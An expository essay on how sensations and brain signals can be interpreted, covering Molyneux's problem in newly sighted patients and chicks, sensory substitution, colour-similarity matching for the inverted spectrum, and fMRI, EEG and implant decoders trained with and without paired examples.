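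Guessing would give 50 percent. Five patients are too few to rule out a weak ability to match touch with sight, but they were clearly worse at it than at matching touch with touch.

Three of the patients retook the touch-to-sight test with new shapes, one after five days, another after a week and the third after nearly five months. All three had improved without any training in between. Discover's *When the Blind Can Suddenly See* puts their later score at about 80 percent. So a few days of looking at and handling things in ordinary life seem to have been enough to learn much of the code.

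Schwenkler (2012), in *On the matching of seen and felt shape by newly sighted subjects*, objected that the patients may not have seen the shapes well enough for a fair test. A person has to recognise a shape's solid form from any angle to match it with one she has felt, but she may need only some simpler feature, such as the number of lines, to match two shapes she sees. The patients' score of 92 percent at matching seen shapes therefore doesn't prove that they saw solid forms. Clarke mentions an earlier patient, MM, who said two years after his operation that he had become better at guessing what he was looking at but was "still guessing".

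Held and colleagues had considered whether the patients improved because their sight did, but doubted it, since other studies suggested that newly sighted people take months to learn to see objects as wholes. They thought it more likely that the patients had learned to match flat features, such as corners and edges, which they could see and feel. Their doubt is reasonable for the two patients who retook the test within a week, but not for the one who waited nearly five months. The researchers left open whether patients who saw solid forms from the start would have passed at once.

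Schwenkler and others suggested easier tests, with flat shapes or moving objects. Clarke replies that these would also be easier to pass by reasoning. A patient who saw four separate corners, without seeing a square, could still guess that they matched the square she had felt. Clarke suggests measuring how fast people answer, because recognition is usually quicker than reasoning.

### Newborn babies and newly hatched chicks

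Babies are too young to reason about corners. *What do We Know about Neonatal Cognition?* describes how researchers test them. They let a newborn hold an object until the baby gets used to it, then show the baby that object and a new one in turn. If the baby looks at one longer than the other, it has apparently connected what it sees with what it felt. Some experiments have found this, but Held and colleagues note that others have had trouble repeating the results. A newborn may also have had some chance to see and touch things before the test.

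Versace, Freeland and Emmerson (2024), in *First-sight recognition of touched objects shows that chicks can solve Molyneux's problem*, avoided that problem by hatching chicks in complete darkness. Each chick spent its first day in a box with two wooden cubes. Some chicks had smooth cubes, and others had cubes with metal bolts sticking out of the sides. Other chicks, recorded with infrared in the same conditions, spent about 59 percent of their time touching the cubes. Young chicks become attached to whatever they grow up with, so the researchers expected them to approach the kind of cube they knew, if they could recognise it.

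The researchers then put each chick in a lit arena with a smooth cube in one corner and a bumpy one in another, both behind mesh. The chicks had never seen anything before. Of the 103 chicks, 72 approached one of the cubes within six minutes. Of the time these chicks spent near either cube, those that had lived with smooth cubes spent 61 percent near the smooth one, and those that had lived with bumpy cubes spent 45 percent there. The groups already differed in the first minute.

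A gap of 16 percentage points is modest. The second group's slight preference for bumpy cubes could be chance, so the evidence comes from the difference between the groups. Both groups had felt cubes, so the chicks had to recognise bumps rather than tell a cube from a sphere. Still, they had never seen and touched anything at the same time, so they can't have learned from paired examples how bumps look.

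Chicks may be born with a link between sight and touch that humans lack. A chick can see and walk soon after hatching, and would benefit from recognising its mother by sight after sitting under her in the dark. Or humans might be born with the link too, but lose it or become unable to use it after years without sight. A day in the dark does not harm a chick's eyes, whereas the patients' sight was still poor. The patients also had a harder task, since a bolt that sticks out a centimetre is easier to notice than the difference between two toy bricks. Finally, researchers can detect a small average preference in 72 chicks that they could easily miss in five patients. So we can't conclude from Held and colleagues' result that all animals have to learn the link, or from the chicks' success that people are born with it.

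If chicks are born with the link, natural selection has supplied part of the code, much as Reid thought our constitution supplies the meaning of an angry face. The chicks are then not working out how a bump looks without knowing any of the code.

### Light in the auditory cortex

Another way to test what a sensation reveals is to send its signal to a different part of the brain. If the auditory cortex produced sensations of sound whatever signal reached it, signals from the eye should make an animal hear. In 2000 Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur tested this with ferrets. They had operated on one side of each animal's brain soon after birth, so that fibres from the eyes grew into the relay station that normally passes signals from the ears to the auditory cortex. The other side still processed sight and sound normally.

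When the ferrets were grown, the researchers trained them to go to one spout for a drink when they heard a sound and to another when they saw a light. During training, they showed lights only to the normal side. They then showed a light to the rewired side, after cutting off its usual visual route, and the ferrets mostly went to the spout for lights. The ferrets stopped doing this when the researchers destroyed the auditory cortex on that side. They had apparently been using auditory cortex to see, though less sharply than normal.

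So a scientist who finds activity in the auditory cortex can't conclude from its location alone that the animal is hearing something. She may learn more from the pattern of the activity. Signals from the eye differ from signals from the ear, partly because neighbouring points in a scene tend to be similar. Sur's group found that cells in the rewired cortex came to respond to the orientation of lines, as cells in the visual cortex do.

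But the experiment doesn't show that the ferrets could tell from the pattern alone that they were seeing. They had lived with the new wiring since infancy, so they'd had months to learn how these signals changed when they moved or bumped into things. Their choice of spout also shows only that they treated the light as more like other lights than like sounds, not what it was like for them.

### Seeing with the skin and the ears

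People can receive an unusual signal without surgery and say what it is like. In 1969 the neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues reported on a dental chair with 400 vibrating points in its back. A television camera controlled the points, so a blind person in the chair felt a rough picture of the scene on her skin. Users soon learned to distinguish lines, and with several hours of practice they could recognise objects such as a cup or a telephone. At first they sometimes needed minutes for each object, but they became much faster.

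Users' descriptions depended on who moved the camera. They mostly described feelings on their backs and had trouble telling shapes apart when it stayed still, but began to describe objects in front of them when they pointed it themselves.

Moving the camera gives the user a kind of paired example, because she knows what she did and feels what changed. If she turns the camera left and the pattern slides right, the object is probably staying still. If she halves her distance from a door, the pattern it makes becomes about twice as wide. A person who feels only a fixed pattern has no such evidence. Teachers also told the users what many of the objects were, so the users did not work out the whole code from movement.

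Another device, the vOICe, turns pictures into sound. The engineer Peter Meijer introduced it in 1992. It scans a picture from left to right about once a second, using high notes for things near the top and loud notes for bright things. In a 2007 experiment by Malika Auvray and colleagues, six blindfolded people practised with it for about 15 hours. They learned to find objects with a hand-held camera and to recognise some of them, but recognition remained slow.

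Noelle Stiles and Shinsuke Shimojo reported in 2015 that people can match some pictures to these sounds without any practice. Most people already associate high notes with high places, and regular stripes make a regular rhythm. The device therefore works partly because its code fits expectations listeners already have. Stiles and Shimojo used still pictures, so some tasks don't require movement. Movement seems to matter most for experiencing the signal as something out in the world.

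### The inverted spectrum

Colour is harder to test than shape because we perceive it only by sight. Suppose tomatoes look to Ben the way grass looks to Ana, and grass looks to him the way tomatoes look to her. Both learned the word "red" from things like tomatoes, so they both call tomatoes red and stop at the same traffic lights. Locke described a version of this case, which is now called the inverted spectrum. If it is possible, people can agree on how to use every colour word while having different experiences of the colours.

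If only red and green were swapped for Ben, his judgements of similarity would reveal it. Ana thinks an orange looks more like a tomato than like grass, but Ben would think it looks more like grass. An undetectable inversion would have to preserve every similarity between colours, which would make it a symmetry of the colours. Many philosophers have doubted that such a symmetry exists. For instance, the strongest yellows are light and the strongest blues are dark, so swapping yellow and blue would make yellow things look darker than blue ones.

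### Matching colours without their names

*Is my “red” your “red”?* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2025) looked for the best match between people's judgements of how similar colours are, without assuming that one person's red corresponds to another's. Masafumi Oizumi, who led the work with Naotsugu Tsuchiya, says in a University of Tokyo press release that researchers need to separate the experience of colours from words such as "red" and "green".

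To see how the matching works, suppose Ana rates the difference between red and orange as 1, between orange and blue as 4, and between red and blue as 5. Ben rates three unnamed colours, giving 1 for A and C, 4 for C and B, and 5 for A and B. The only way to match all three numbers is to pair A with red, C with orange and B with blue. If orange and blue had also differed by 5, swapping red and orange would have left the ratings unchanged, so we could not have used them to tell those two colours apart.

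The experiment did this with 93 colours:

1. People rated online how different pairs of colours looked. The sample included 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 who had reported being colour-blind and then taken a test to confirm it. Most of the latter probably had trouble with red and green.
2. There were 4,371 possible pairs, and each person rated at most 162 of them. The researchers therefore pooled the ratings of 128 people at a time.
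3. For each group, a program arranged the colours as points in a space, so that colours people found more different were further apart.
4. Another program took the points of two groups, without knowing which colours they were, and looked for the pairing that best preserved the distances. There are more than 10¹⁴⁴ ways to pair 93 colours one to one, so it could not try them all. It ran 200 searches from different starting points and kept the best fit.
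5. The researchers then checked how often the program had paired a colour with itself.

They repeated this with 20 random choices of groups. The table gives the averages, including how often the right colour was among the program's top three or top five matches.

| Groups | Best match | Top three | Top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
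| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

The similarities between colours are therefore uneven enough for a program to tell most of them apart, at least roughly, without names or examples. The program failed to match colours between colour-blind viewers and the others, probably because reds and greens were close together for the colour-blind groups and far apart for the rest.

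Two structures can fail to match even when they are partly alike. In one comparison between a typical and a colour-blind group, the two sets of distances had a fairly high correlation of 0.66. In the researchers' simulations, pairs of structures with a correlation of about 0.7 could match almost perfectly or no better than chance. A difference in one region can cause the program to match the rest incorrectly.

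The successful matches also don't show that individuals judge similarities the same way. Suppose half of all people with typical colour vision judged similarities in one way and half in another. Each random group of 128 would contain about 64 of each, so the pooled ratings of two groups would still match. Kawakita and colleagues say that they compared only groups. They estimate that comparing individuals would require more than 4,000 ratings from each person, and they plan to collect them.

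### Whether the same structure means the same experience

Even a perfect match between two individuals would not rule out every version of the inverted spectrum. Suppose Ben has the same three experiences as Ana, but red looks to him as blue looks to her, and blue looks to him as red looks to her. He will rate red and orange as 4 apart, and the program will pair his red with her blue. So the method can detect an inversion that only rearranges Ana's experiences, provided the similarities have no symmetry. But if Ben's experiences are unlike any of Ana's, yet differ from one another by the same amounts as hers do, he will give the same ratings as she does, and the program will pair his red with hers.

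Allen makes a similar objection in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*. He argues that if two people see red differently, they see every other colour differently too, even though the structure of their experiences may be the same. He also points out that large language models can produce human-like colour similarities, which doesn't show that they experience colour. *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* uses the same method and reports such a match between GPT-4 and people with typical colour vision.

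Kawakita and colleagues accept this. They say a matching structure is necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experiences, and they do not claim that language models are conscious. They also conjecture that if two structures don't match exactly, the experiences must differ. On their view, similarity ratings could show that Ben's colours differ from Ana's but could never prove that they are the same.

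Some structuralists would go further. *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness* describes an approach that defines the redness of red by its relations to other experiences, such as being more like orange than like blue. If redness is only its place in the full set of relations, a perfect match of those relations would be enough. But this settles the question by definition, and someone who can imagine Ben's unfamiliar colours will reject the definition. Infobae's *Nuevas técnicas permiten analizar la estructura de las experiencias conscientes* (2026) reports that the philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch thinks some qualities can't be explained in terms of relations.

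Adding relations can at least make the test stricter. Kawakita and colleagues suggest asking people to compare experiences from different senses, such as colours and musical notes. *Principal bundle geometry of qualia* proposes comparing two people's structures as a whole, including their symmetries, because structures that differ overall might still match in parts.

It is also unclear how far the ratings reflect experience. People may rate red and orange as similar partly because they know both are called warm colours. Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025) reports that children and adults judged colour similarities in much the same way, although children's use of colour names changes a lot with age. This suggests that the judgments don't depend heavily on vocabulary. Bosten and Franklin (2025), in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, reply that such results may not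 reveal anything about colour experience. They also argue that the small differences between age groups could come from noisier answers by the younger children.

The neuroscientist Lucia Melloni worries that the ratings may measure memory. According to Infobae, her team has therefore shown people colours briefly before hiding them with another image. People's ratings formed a coherent structure when they noticed the colours and a chaotic one when they didn't. This suggests that the structure depends on noticing the colours, but people who noticed them could presumably also remember them better, so the result doesn't fully answer her worry.

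Taste and smell may be a better test of what similarity ratings can add, because people know less about their structure beforehand. *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* (2026) proposes using such ratings to check the structures that integrated information theory derives from the brain. Its example is whether most people would find a dry red wine more like a sweet red or a dry white. A researcher would then have to show that the relations she calculated from the brain's causes and effects matched the ones people reported.

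## Brain decoders trained on paired examples

The program that matched people's colours had no names to work with. Most researchers who read brain signals make the task easier by recording a person's brain activity while they know what the person is seeing, hearing or trying to say, then training a decoder on these pairs.

Suppose a researcher wants to tell from a brain scan whether a volunteer is looking at a chair or a shoe. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow nerve cell activity, in thousands of blocks of tissue a few millimetres across. She uses only two of these blocks. Their signals average 8 and 3 when the volunteer looks at chairs, and 5 and 6 when he looks at shoes. In a new scan the signals are 7 and 4, which is closer to the averages for chairs, so the decoder outputs "chair".

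She has to test the decoder on new scans because, with thousands of blocks and only a few dozen scans, a model can find a difference between any two groups, even if she sorted the scans by tossing a coin. A decoder that passes this test can still output only the labels it was trained on. If the volunteer looks at a giraffe, this decoder will output "chair" or "shoe".

She can get round this limit with an encoding model, which predicts brain activity from a description of the stimulus. Once she has trained the model, she can describe something the volunteer has never seen in the scanner, predict the activity it should produce, and compare the prediction with a recording.

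In 2001 James Haxby and colleagues used patterns of activity in the visual cortex to tell whether people were looking at faces, houses, chairs, shoes or other kinds of object. In 2008 Kendrick Kay and colleagues trained encoding models on 1,750 photographs and used them to identify which of 120 new photographs a person was viewing. They were right 92 percent of the time for one person and 72 percent for another.

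### Decoding the gist of a story

Speech is harder to decode with fMRI than photographs. The blood's response to a word takes about ten seconds to rise and fall, and people usually say at least two words a second, so each scan mixes the effects of twenty words or more. Tang, LeBel and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, dealt with this by comparing whole stretches of text with the recordings:

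1. Three people each listened to 16 hours of stories in the scanner. A language model turned the words into lists of numbers, and the researchers trained an encoding model for each person to predict brain activity from these numbers.
2. The person then listened to a new story. The language model proposed likely next words for each of the texts that the decoder was considering.
3. The encoding model predicted the brain activity that each of these longer texts would produce.
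4. The decoder kept the texts whose predictions best matched the recording, and repeated the process.

The results varied a lot from one sentence to the next. When the narrator has run away, crying, without shoes or a wallet, one participant's decoder produced "i was crying i didn't have my purse", while another's produced something about not having friends. When the narrator lights her cigarette, the first decoder produced text about a needle full of blood. NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023) gives a more successful example, in which "I don't have my driver's license yet" became "she has not even started to learn to drive yet".

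The text was closer in meaning to the original than expected by chance at 72 to 82 percent of the time points, but it reproduced the exact wording poorly. Its word error rate was above 90 percent. This rate is the number of words one would have to add, remove or replace to recover the original, divided by the number of words in the original.

The 16 hours of stories provided the paired examples, because the researchers knew which words each person had heard and when. The language model supplied the grammar and the list of candidate words. If it gave a word too low a probability, the decoder never compared that word with the brain data. The model could also fill gaps with plausible but invented words, so a fluent sentence was not necessarily accurate.

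The decoders also worked on some material unlike their training data. When participants imagined telling one of five short stories, the researchers could tell from the decoded text which story it was. When participants watched silent films, the decoders produced rough descriptions of the events.

A decoder trained on one person did not work on another. While listening, participants could also defeat their own decoder by naming and imagining animals or by telling themselves a different story. Dennett's Sam could therefore have protected his secret by refusing to train the decoder, and perhaps by thinking about animals if someone had trained it anyway.

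### Transferring a decoder to another person

People's brains differ in shape and in where the same words produce activity, so a decoder trained on one person needs a way to translate another person's recordings. Tang and Huth (2024), in *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, built a converter for this using three participants, treating each in turn as the new person and the other two as references. They trained the references' decoders on 10 hours of stories. They then trained the converter on recordings of all three people hearing the same stories, or watching the same silent films, to predict activity at each point in a reference brain from activity in the new person's brain.

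With a converter trained on 70 minutes of recordings, the borrowed decoders' text scored 9.2 standard deviations above chance if participants had listened to stories during the recordings and 8.3 if they had watched films. Both scores were more than half the 15.3 reached by a decoder trained on 10 hours of the participant's own data. The borrowed decoders also beat decoders trained from scratch on the same 70 minutes.

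In the version with films, the new person supplied no paired examples of words and brain activity. Instead, the researchers matched the new person's recordings to those of reference participants who had watched the same films and whose brain activity had already been paired with words. This works only if films produce patterns of activity related to those that stories produce. Huth and Tang (2025), in *Semantic language decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, present the method as a possible help for people who have trouble both speaking and understanding speech, who may not be able to follow hours of stories.

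The method also weakens one privacy protection. The new person still has to cooperate, but someone who agrees to watch silent films may not realise that their brain recordings could help researchers decode language.

*Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) found that recording more hours from each person improved decoding more than adding people did. The study had only eight participants, with 13.5 hours of data each, so the result could differ with a much larger group.

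### Remembered videos and inner speech

When someone remembers a scene, there is no stimulus to pair with the brain recording. In *Mind captioning* (2025), Tomoyasu Horikawa therefore trained a decoder on fMRI recordings of six participants watching videos, then applied it while they recalled the videos. People had written captions for the videos, and a language model turned each caption into a list of numbers, which the decoder learned to predict from the recordings.

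The program started with no useful text and built each description over many rounds. A second language model suggested changes to the words, and the program kept those that brought the numbers representing the text closer to the numbers decoded from the brain. For a video of someone jumping off a waterfall, an early attempt was "spring flow", and after a hundred rounds the text mentioned a person jumping over a deep waterfall. The descriptions identified the right video from among 100 about half the time when participants watched it, and nearly 40 percent of the time for the best participants when they recalled it.

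The participants had just read a prompt that told them which video to recall, and because blood flow responds slowly, the recordings could still have reflected that reading. Horikawa replies that he trained the decoder on videos without language, and that the descriptions were better during recall than during reading and preparation. This makes it unlikely that the decoder was just picking up the prompt. He still wants to test the method on daydreams and dreams, using what people report afterwards. He calls it an interpretive interface rather than a literal reconstruction of what is in someone's mind.

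Electrodes inside the brain give much faster and more precise signals than a scanner. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025), by Erin Kunz and colleagues, reports on four people who had lost most or all of their ability to speak and had electrodes in the motor cortex, which controls movement. The researchers showed them sentences and asked them to imagine saying the words. A decoder estimated which speech sounds they were imagining, and a language model turned these estimates into likely sentences from a vocabulary of 125,000 words. The word error rate was between 26 and 54 percent, so about three words in four were right for the best participant.

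These participants supplied the paired examples by following instructions. Their own thoughts were much harder to read. The researchers could detect some inner speech when participants counted shapes or remembered a sequence, but could not decode complete, intelligible sentences when participants thought freely. Such sentences would also have been hard to check, because nobody had written down what the person was thinking.

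*Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns* (2026) notes that signals for moving the mouth and tongue are usually weak unless someone deliberately tries to speak. A decoder that uses them should therefore reveal less than one that reads meanings. But Kunz and colleagues found that inner speech produced a weaker version of the pattern for attempted speech, so a device built to decode attempts might sometimes pick up words its user wanted to keep private. As safeguards, they tested training the decoder to ignore inner speech and keeping it locked until the user imagined the password "chitty chitty bang bang", which it recognised more than 98 percent of the time.

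### What the brain signal adds to the language model

A language model can make a weak brain signal look much more informative than it is. Suppose a decoder has to choose between "a cup of coffee" and "a cup of toffee". The language model gives "coffee" a probability 1,000 times as high as "toffee", but the recording favours "toffee" by 50 to 1. If the decoder multiplies these odds, "coffee" still wins by 20 to 1. This choice will usually be right, because people rarely talk about cups of toffee, but it follows the language model and goes against the evidence from the brain.

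The fairest check is to give the same program random noise instead of a recording. In 2024 Hyejeong Jo and colleagues did this with several programs that turned electrical signals measured on the scalp, known as electroencephalography (EEG), into text. The programs scored about as well on noise as on real recordings. Some earlier tests had also given the program the correct previous words before it predicted the next one, which a language model can often do without brain data.

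*Brain-CLIPLM* (2026) therefore sets a more modest target. Its decoder finds keywords in the EEG, and a language model builds a sentence around them. In comparisons with control conditions, the recordings contributed information about the particular sentence beyond what the language model could predict without them, but the final wording still comes largely from the language model.

d’Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025), in *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, avoided whole sentences and tried to identify one word at a time. They combined recordings from 723 people who read or heard a total of five million words in three languages. Some recordings were EEG and others used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields. MEG worked better than EEG, and reading worked better than listening. Performance kept improving with more data.

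Their decoder could also identify words that were not in its training set. A decoder can do this if it learns to predict embeddings, like those programs use to match words across languages, and not just labels. For example, after learning from "cat", "dog" and "horse", it may predict an embedding for "donkey" that is close enough to the correct one to find the word in a list.

### A decoder described as unsupervised

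*Data-driven ANN-based visual decoding enables unsupervised functional alignment* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that reconstructs videos from the activity of monkeys' brain cells. The network learned from recordings that were each paired with the correct video. Someone who read only the title could easily think otherwise, because "unsupervised" in machine learning usually means that a program learns without being given the right answers.

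The data came from two monkeys. Each video began with one of four shapes, which told the monkey whether to judge colour or direction of movement. It then showed 400 dots in one of four colours, moving in one of four directions, so there were 64 combinations of shape, colour and direction. The monkey gave its answer by looking left or right.

The network received the activity of 140 recording sites in six brain regions and produced a video. Training changed the network to make this video more like the one the monkey had watched. Even before training, the researchers needed to know which type of video the monkey had watched in each trial. The electrodes had moved between sessions, so the researchers built each input by pooling recordings from trials with the same type of video.

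The network had to learn only the functions of the brain regions. Zhang and colleagues did not specify, for instance, that the middle temporal area, or MT, responds strongly to movement. After training, they set the input from one region at a time to zero and looked at what went wrong. Removing MT changed the direction of the dots by an average of 31 degrees, and removing V4, which responds to shape, did the most damage to the shapes. Both results agreed with what neuroscientists already knew.

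The reconstructions were almost perfect, but the test videos were of the same 64 types as the training videos, so the network could do very well just by identifying the type, which takes only 6 bits of information. It did not have to produce a new shape or colour. When the researchers removed V4, the network produced a blend of familiar shapes rather than visual noise, which they attribute to the small set of videos it had learned.

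Removing data from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) made the reproduced colours less accurate than removing data from any other region. Zhang and colleagues do not conclude that LIP encodes colour. The monkeys had to make decisions about colour, and attention and decision signals in LIP could have varied with it. The colours could also be read from other regions. When the researchers trained a separate network on each region, the MT network reproduced the colours with a correlation of 0.9997, slightly better than the LIP and V4 networks.

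### Whether the brain uses what a decoder finds

J. Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein would say that this result is not enough to show that MT represents colour. In *Decoding the Brain* (2019), they criticise the "decoder's dictum", the assumption that if researchers can decode information from a pattern of brain activity, they have strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. NIH makes this kind of inference about the story decoder, which worked well with recordings from a single region. NIH says this suggests that each region separately represents words and phrases.

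Decoding information from part of the nervous system doesn't prove that that part represents it. Everything a person learns by sight depends on signals from her retinas, so a powerful enough decoder could tell from those signals alone whether she was looking at her mother or her aunt. Yet few neuroscientists would say that the retina represents her mother. The brain still has to process the signals much further before she can recognise anyone.

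Many researchers try to exclude such cases by using only linear decoders, which add up the signals with different weights and check whether the total passes a threshold. A nerve cell can do something roughly similar with the signals it receives, so if a linear decoder can find the information, perhaps other cells can too. But linear decoders miss some codes. Suppose two cells both fire or both stay silent when a pair of pictures match, and only one of them fires when the pictures differ. A linear decoder can't separate matching pairs from different ones, whatever its weights and threshold.

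Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein answer that this shows at most that other cells could use the information. Those cells may not be connected to the place where the researcher found the information, or may respond to something else. An fMRI decoder also adds up measurements of blood oxygen, which no nerve cell receives.

A decoder's success also doesn't show which feature of the brain activity it uses, and that feature may not be the one its makers expected. In 2005 two groups used fMRI to decode the tilt of lines from the primary visual cortex. Cells there that prefer the same tilt form clusters much smaller than an fMRI block, and many researchers thought the decoders were picking up slight unevenness in how each block sampled the clusters. In 2011 Jeremy Freeman and colleagues found that the decoders depended on a much coarser pattern across the visual cortex.

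The same problem affects claims about shared meaning. *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI* describes decoders that are trained on brain activity from both pictures and captions and are meant to use patterns common to the two. A reviewer of the paper objected that people may picture a scene when they read about it, or describe a picture to themselves. A decoder could then work on both without finding an abstract representation of the scene. People watching silent films in the scanner may also have narrated them in their heads.

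Failing to decode information from a brain recording does not prove that the brain lacks it. In 2015 Julien Dubois and colleagues found that single cells in areas of monkeys' brains that respond to faces distinguished one face from another, but a decoder trained on fMRI recordings of the same areas could not.

Neuroscientists have better evidence that the brain uses the information they decode when the decoded pattern predicts what someone does. In 2007 Mark Williams and colleagues asked people to sort shapes into categories. The researchers could identify the category from activity in two parts of the visual cortex, but the patterns were weaker during wrong answers in only one of them. That suggests people relied on the information in that part and not in the other. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein recommend connecting decoders with behaviour in ways like this.

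The evidence is stronger still if changing the activity changes the behaviour. In 1990 Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome applied small electric currents to groups of cells in MT that responded most strongly to a particular direction of movement. Monkeys watching moving dots then reported that direction more often. Katz and colleagues, who had found no change in behaviour when they silenced the parietal area LIP, found that silencing MT made the monkeys' judgments of movement much worse. Zhang and colleagues could not run such a test because they used existing recordings. Setting an input to zero shows what their network relied on, but the monkey may have relied on something else.

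Many neuroscientists accept this limit and still defend decoding. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and Pamela Douglas wrote in 2019 that a decoder can show whether a region contains certain information in a form that the decoder can exploit. That is worth knowing because a region cannot guide behaviour with information it does not have. Such a decoder is also enough for many practical purposes. A paralysed person who wants to write a message needs it to get the words right, whether or not it uses the same features of the signal as her brain does. *Two Kinds of Mental Privacy* (2026) makes a related distinction between decoding a thought and finding a correlation with a trait or state, such as fatigue. A headset could reliably detect that its wearer was tired without reading her thoughts.

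### Whether the brain has a code at all

The neuroscientist Romain Brette, whose 2019 paper rejects neural coding as a basis for theories of the brain, objects more generally that an experimenter often finds a code only because she has fixed everything else. Suppose she shows flashes of equal brightness and varies only their wavelength. The response of a single cone cell in the eye then changes with the wavelength, so she might say that the cell encodes it. But if the brightness can vary too, a dim flash at the cell's preferred wavelength can produce the same response as a bright flash at another. Her rule for reading the cell depended on the brightness being constant, and the cell's signal doesn't contain that information.

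One reply is that the brain uses more than one cell. Most people have three types of cone, and comparing their responses removes much of the confusion between wavelength and brightness. This answers the example but not the whole objection, because the light reaching the cones also depends on whether an object is in sunshine or under a lamp. The brain would need to account for the lighting too, and an experimenter who always used the same lamp would not notice this.

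Brette also thinks that talk of codes is misleading about what nerve cells do. Unlike a message, which can wait until someone reads it, a nerve impulse makes other cells more or less likely to fire and helps to move the body, which changes what the senses receive next. He thinks a theory of the brain should explain how these effects produce behaviour, which a table pairing impulses with stimuli doesn't do.

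David Barack and Andrew Jaegle replied that he misunderstands the purpose of claims about coding. Scientists often explain a system by dividing it into parts and asking what each contributes. Someone who says MT encodes direction can be describing one step in a larger causal process, without claiming that the step explains behaviour by itself. Salzman's experiment supports this reply, because the cells' preferred direction predicted how stimulating them would change the monkeys' judgments.

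Brette's point about context still matters for decoders trained on pairs, because the pairs come from particular conditions. In one test outside those conditions, the story decoders produced recognisable descriptions of silent films, which were very different from their training material. Zhang and colleagues tested their network only on new examples of the 64 types of video it had learned.

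## Brain recordings decoded without paired examples

Researchers cannot always collect paired examples. Someone who has lost an arm can still try to move it, but there is no movement to pair with the brain activity. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, says that willing a movement is different from imagining one with an arm that isn't there. In 2017 he, Eva Dyer and colleagues published a way to decode animals' movements without pairs, using brain recordings and general knowledge of how the animals usually move.

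### Decoding movements from their statistics

Three macaques guided a cursor to targets on a screen, two by reaching and the third by pushing with its wrist. According to Scientific American's *Cracking the Brain’s Enigma Code*, electrodes recorded about 100 neurons in each monkey's motor cortex. In *Researchers use WWII code-breaking techniques to interpret brain data* (2017), Kording compares training a decoder on paired examples to breaking a code with both the encrypted message and the original. He wanted to work from the encrypted message alone.

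The method, called distribution alignment decoding, works as follows:

1. Count how often each neuron fires in successive short periods. With 100 neurons, each period gives a list of 100 numbers.
2. Neurons tend to fire together in a few patterns, so a program can summarise most of the activity with two or three numbers per period. Plotted as points, the periods form a cloud.
3. Plot a second cloud that shows how often the animals make each kind of movement. These movements don't have to come from the same time as the brain recordings.
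4. Rotate the first cloud until it matches the second as closely as possible.
5. Use the best rotation to turn new brain activity into predicted movements.

The program measures the mismatch in step 4 with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. Suppose a monkey reaches right half of the time, left a quarter of the time, and up and down an eighth of the time each. A decoder that is half a turn out will report left half of the time and right a quarter of the time. For each direction, the program multiplies the frequency in the decoder's output by the logarithm of that frequency divided by the usual one, and then adds up the results:

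0.5 × log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.25) + 0.25 × log₂(0.25 ÷ 0.5) = 0.25 bits

Up and down add nothing to the score because their frequencies are right. The correct decoder would score 0, but so would its mirror image, which swaps up and down.

Dyer and colleagues left out reaches towards certain targets to avoid such symmetries. If a monkey reaches equally often towards eight evenly spaced targets, the pattern looks the same after eight rotations (counting no rotation as one) and eight reflections, so 16 decoders fit equally well. Leaving out one or two targets always preserves at least one reflection symmetry, but leaving out three with unequal gaps between them, such as north, north-east and south-east, removes every symmetry.

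The researchers could leave out those reaches only because they knew which target the monkey was aiming at each time. They didn't give the decoder this information, but they used it to make the problem solvable. A person's everyday movements may already be uneven enough, though this experiment doesn't show that.

On individual trials, the best model predicted the monkeys' movements about as well as some basic decoders trained on paired examples. Dyer told Scientific American that it was "not yet a competitive method" compared with the best decoders. The team also tried using one monkey's movements to decode another monkey's brain activity, which would remove the need to record the second monkey's movements. However, both monkeys had done the same task, so the researchers already knew a lot about the second monkey's likely movements.

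Kording likens the method to breaking Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War, and thinks the brain should be easier because nothing in it is deliberately hidden. The comparison is loose, because British codebreakers relied heavily on guessing words that a message probably contained, which gave them something close to paired examples. Distribution alignment is more like solving a simple substitution cipher from letter frequencies. Dabagia, Kording and Dyer call the decoding "nearly unsupervised" in *Comparing high-dimensional neural recordings by aligning their low-dimensional latent representations* (2022).

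Lee, Dabagia and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Optimal Transport for Multimodal Distribution Alignment*, improved the method by using clusters in the data. Reaches in one direction, for example, may produce a cluster of similar brain activity. Their program finds the best rotation for each possible pair of clusters, then looks for a single rotation that suits the best-matching pairs. This helped with symmetric movements, since evenly spaced clusters may still differ in shape. They also proved that, under certain conditions, the program will probably pair the clusters correctly if swapping any two would worsen the fit by a large enough margin. The required margin shrinks as the amount of data grows.

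### Maps from place cells

Distribution alignment requires knowing how the animals tend to move. Other researchers have asked how much they can learn about an animal's surroundings from its brain activity alone. Each place cell in a rat's hippocampus fires mainly in one part of the enclosure, called its place field. Researchers normally find these fields by tracking the rat while they record the cells. *Cell Groups Reveal Structure of Stimulus Space* (Curto and Itskov, 2008) points out that the rest of the brain can't do this, because it has no independent view of the world to compare with the cells' activity. Glanvill had raised much the same problem about the soul.

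But the brain can compare cells with one another. If two cells often fire within a quarter of a second of each other, their fields probably overlap. Suppose each pair of cells A, B and C sometimes fires together, but all three never do. Their fields must then surround a gap. If no other cell's field covers the gap, it is probably a hole in the enclosure or an obstacle the rat walks around.

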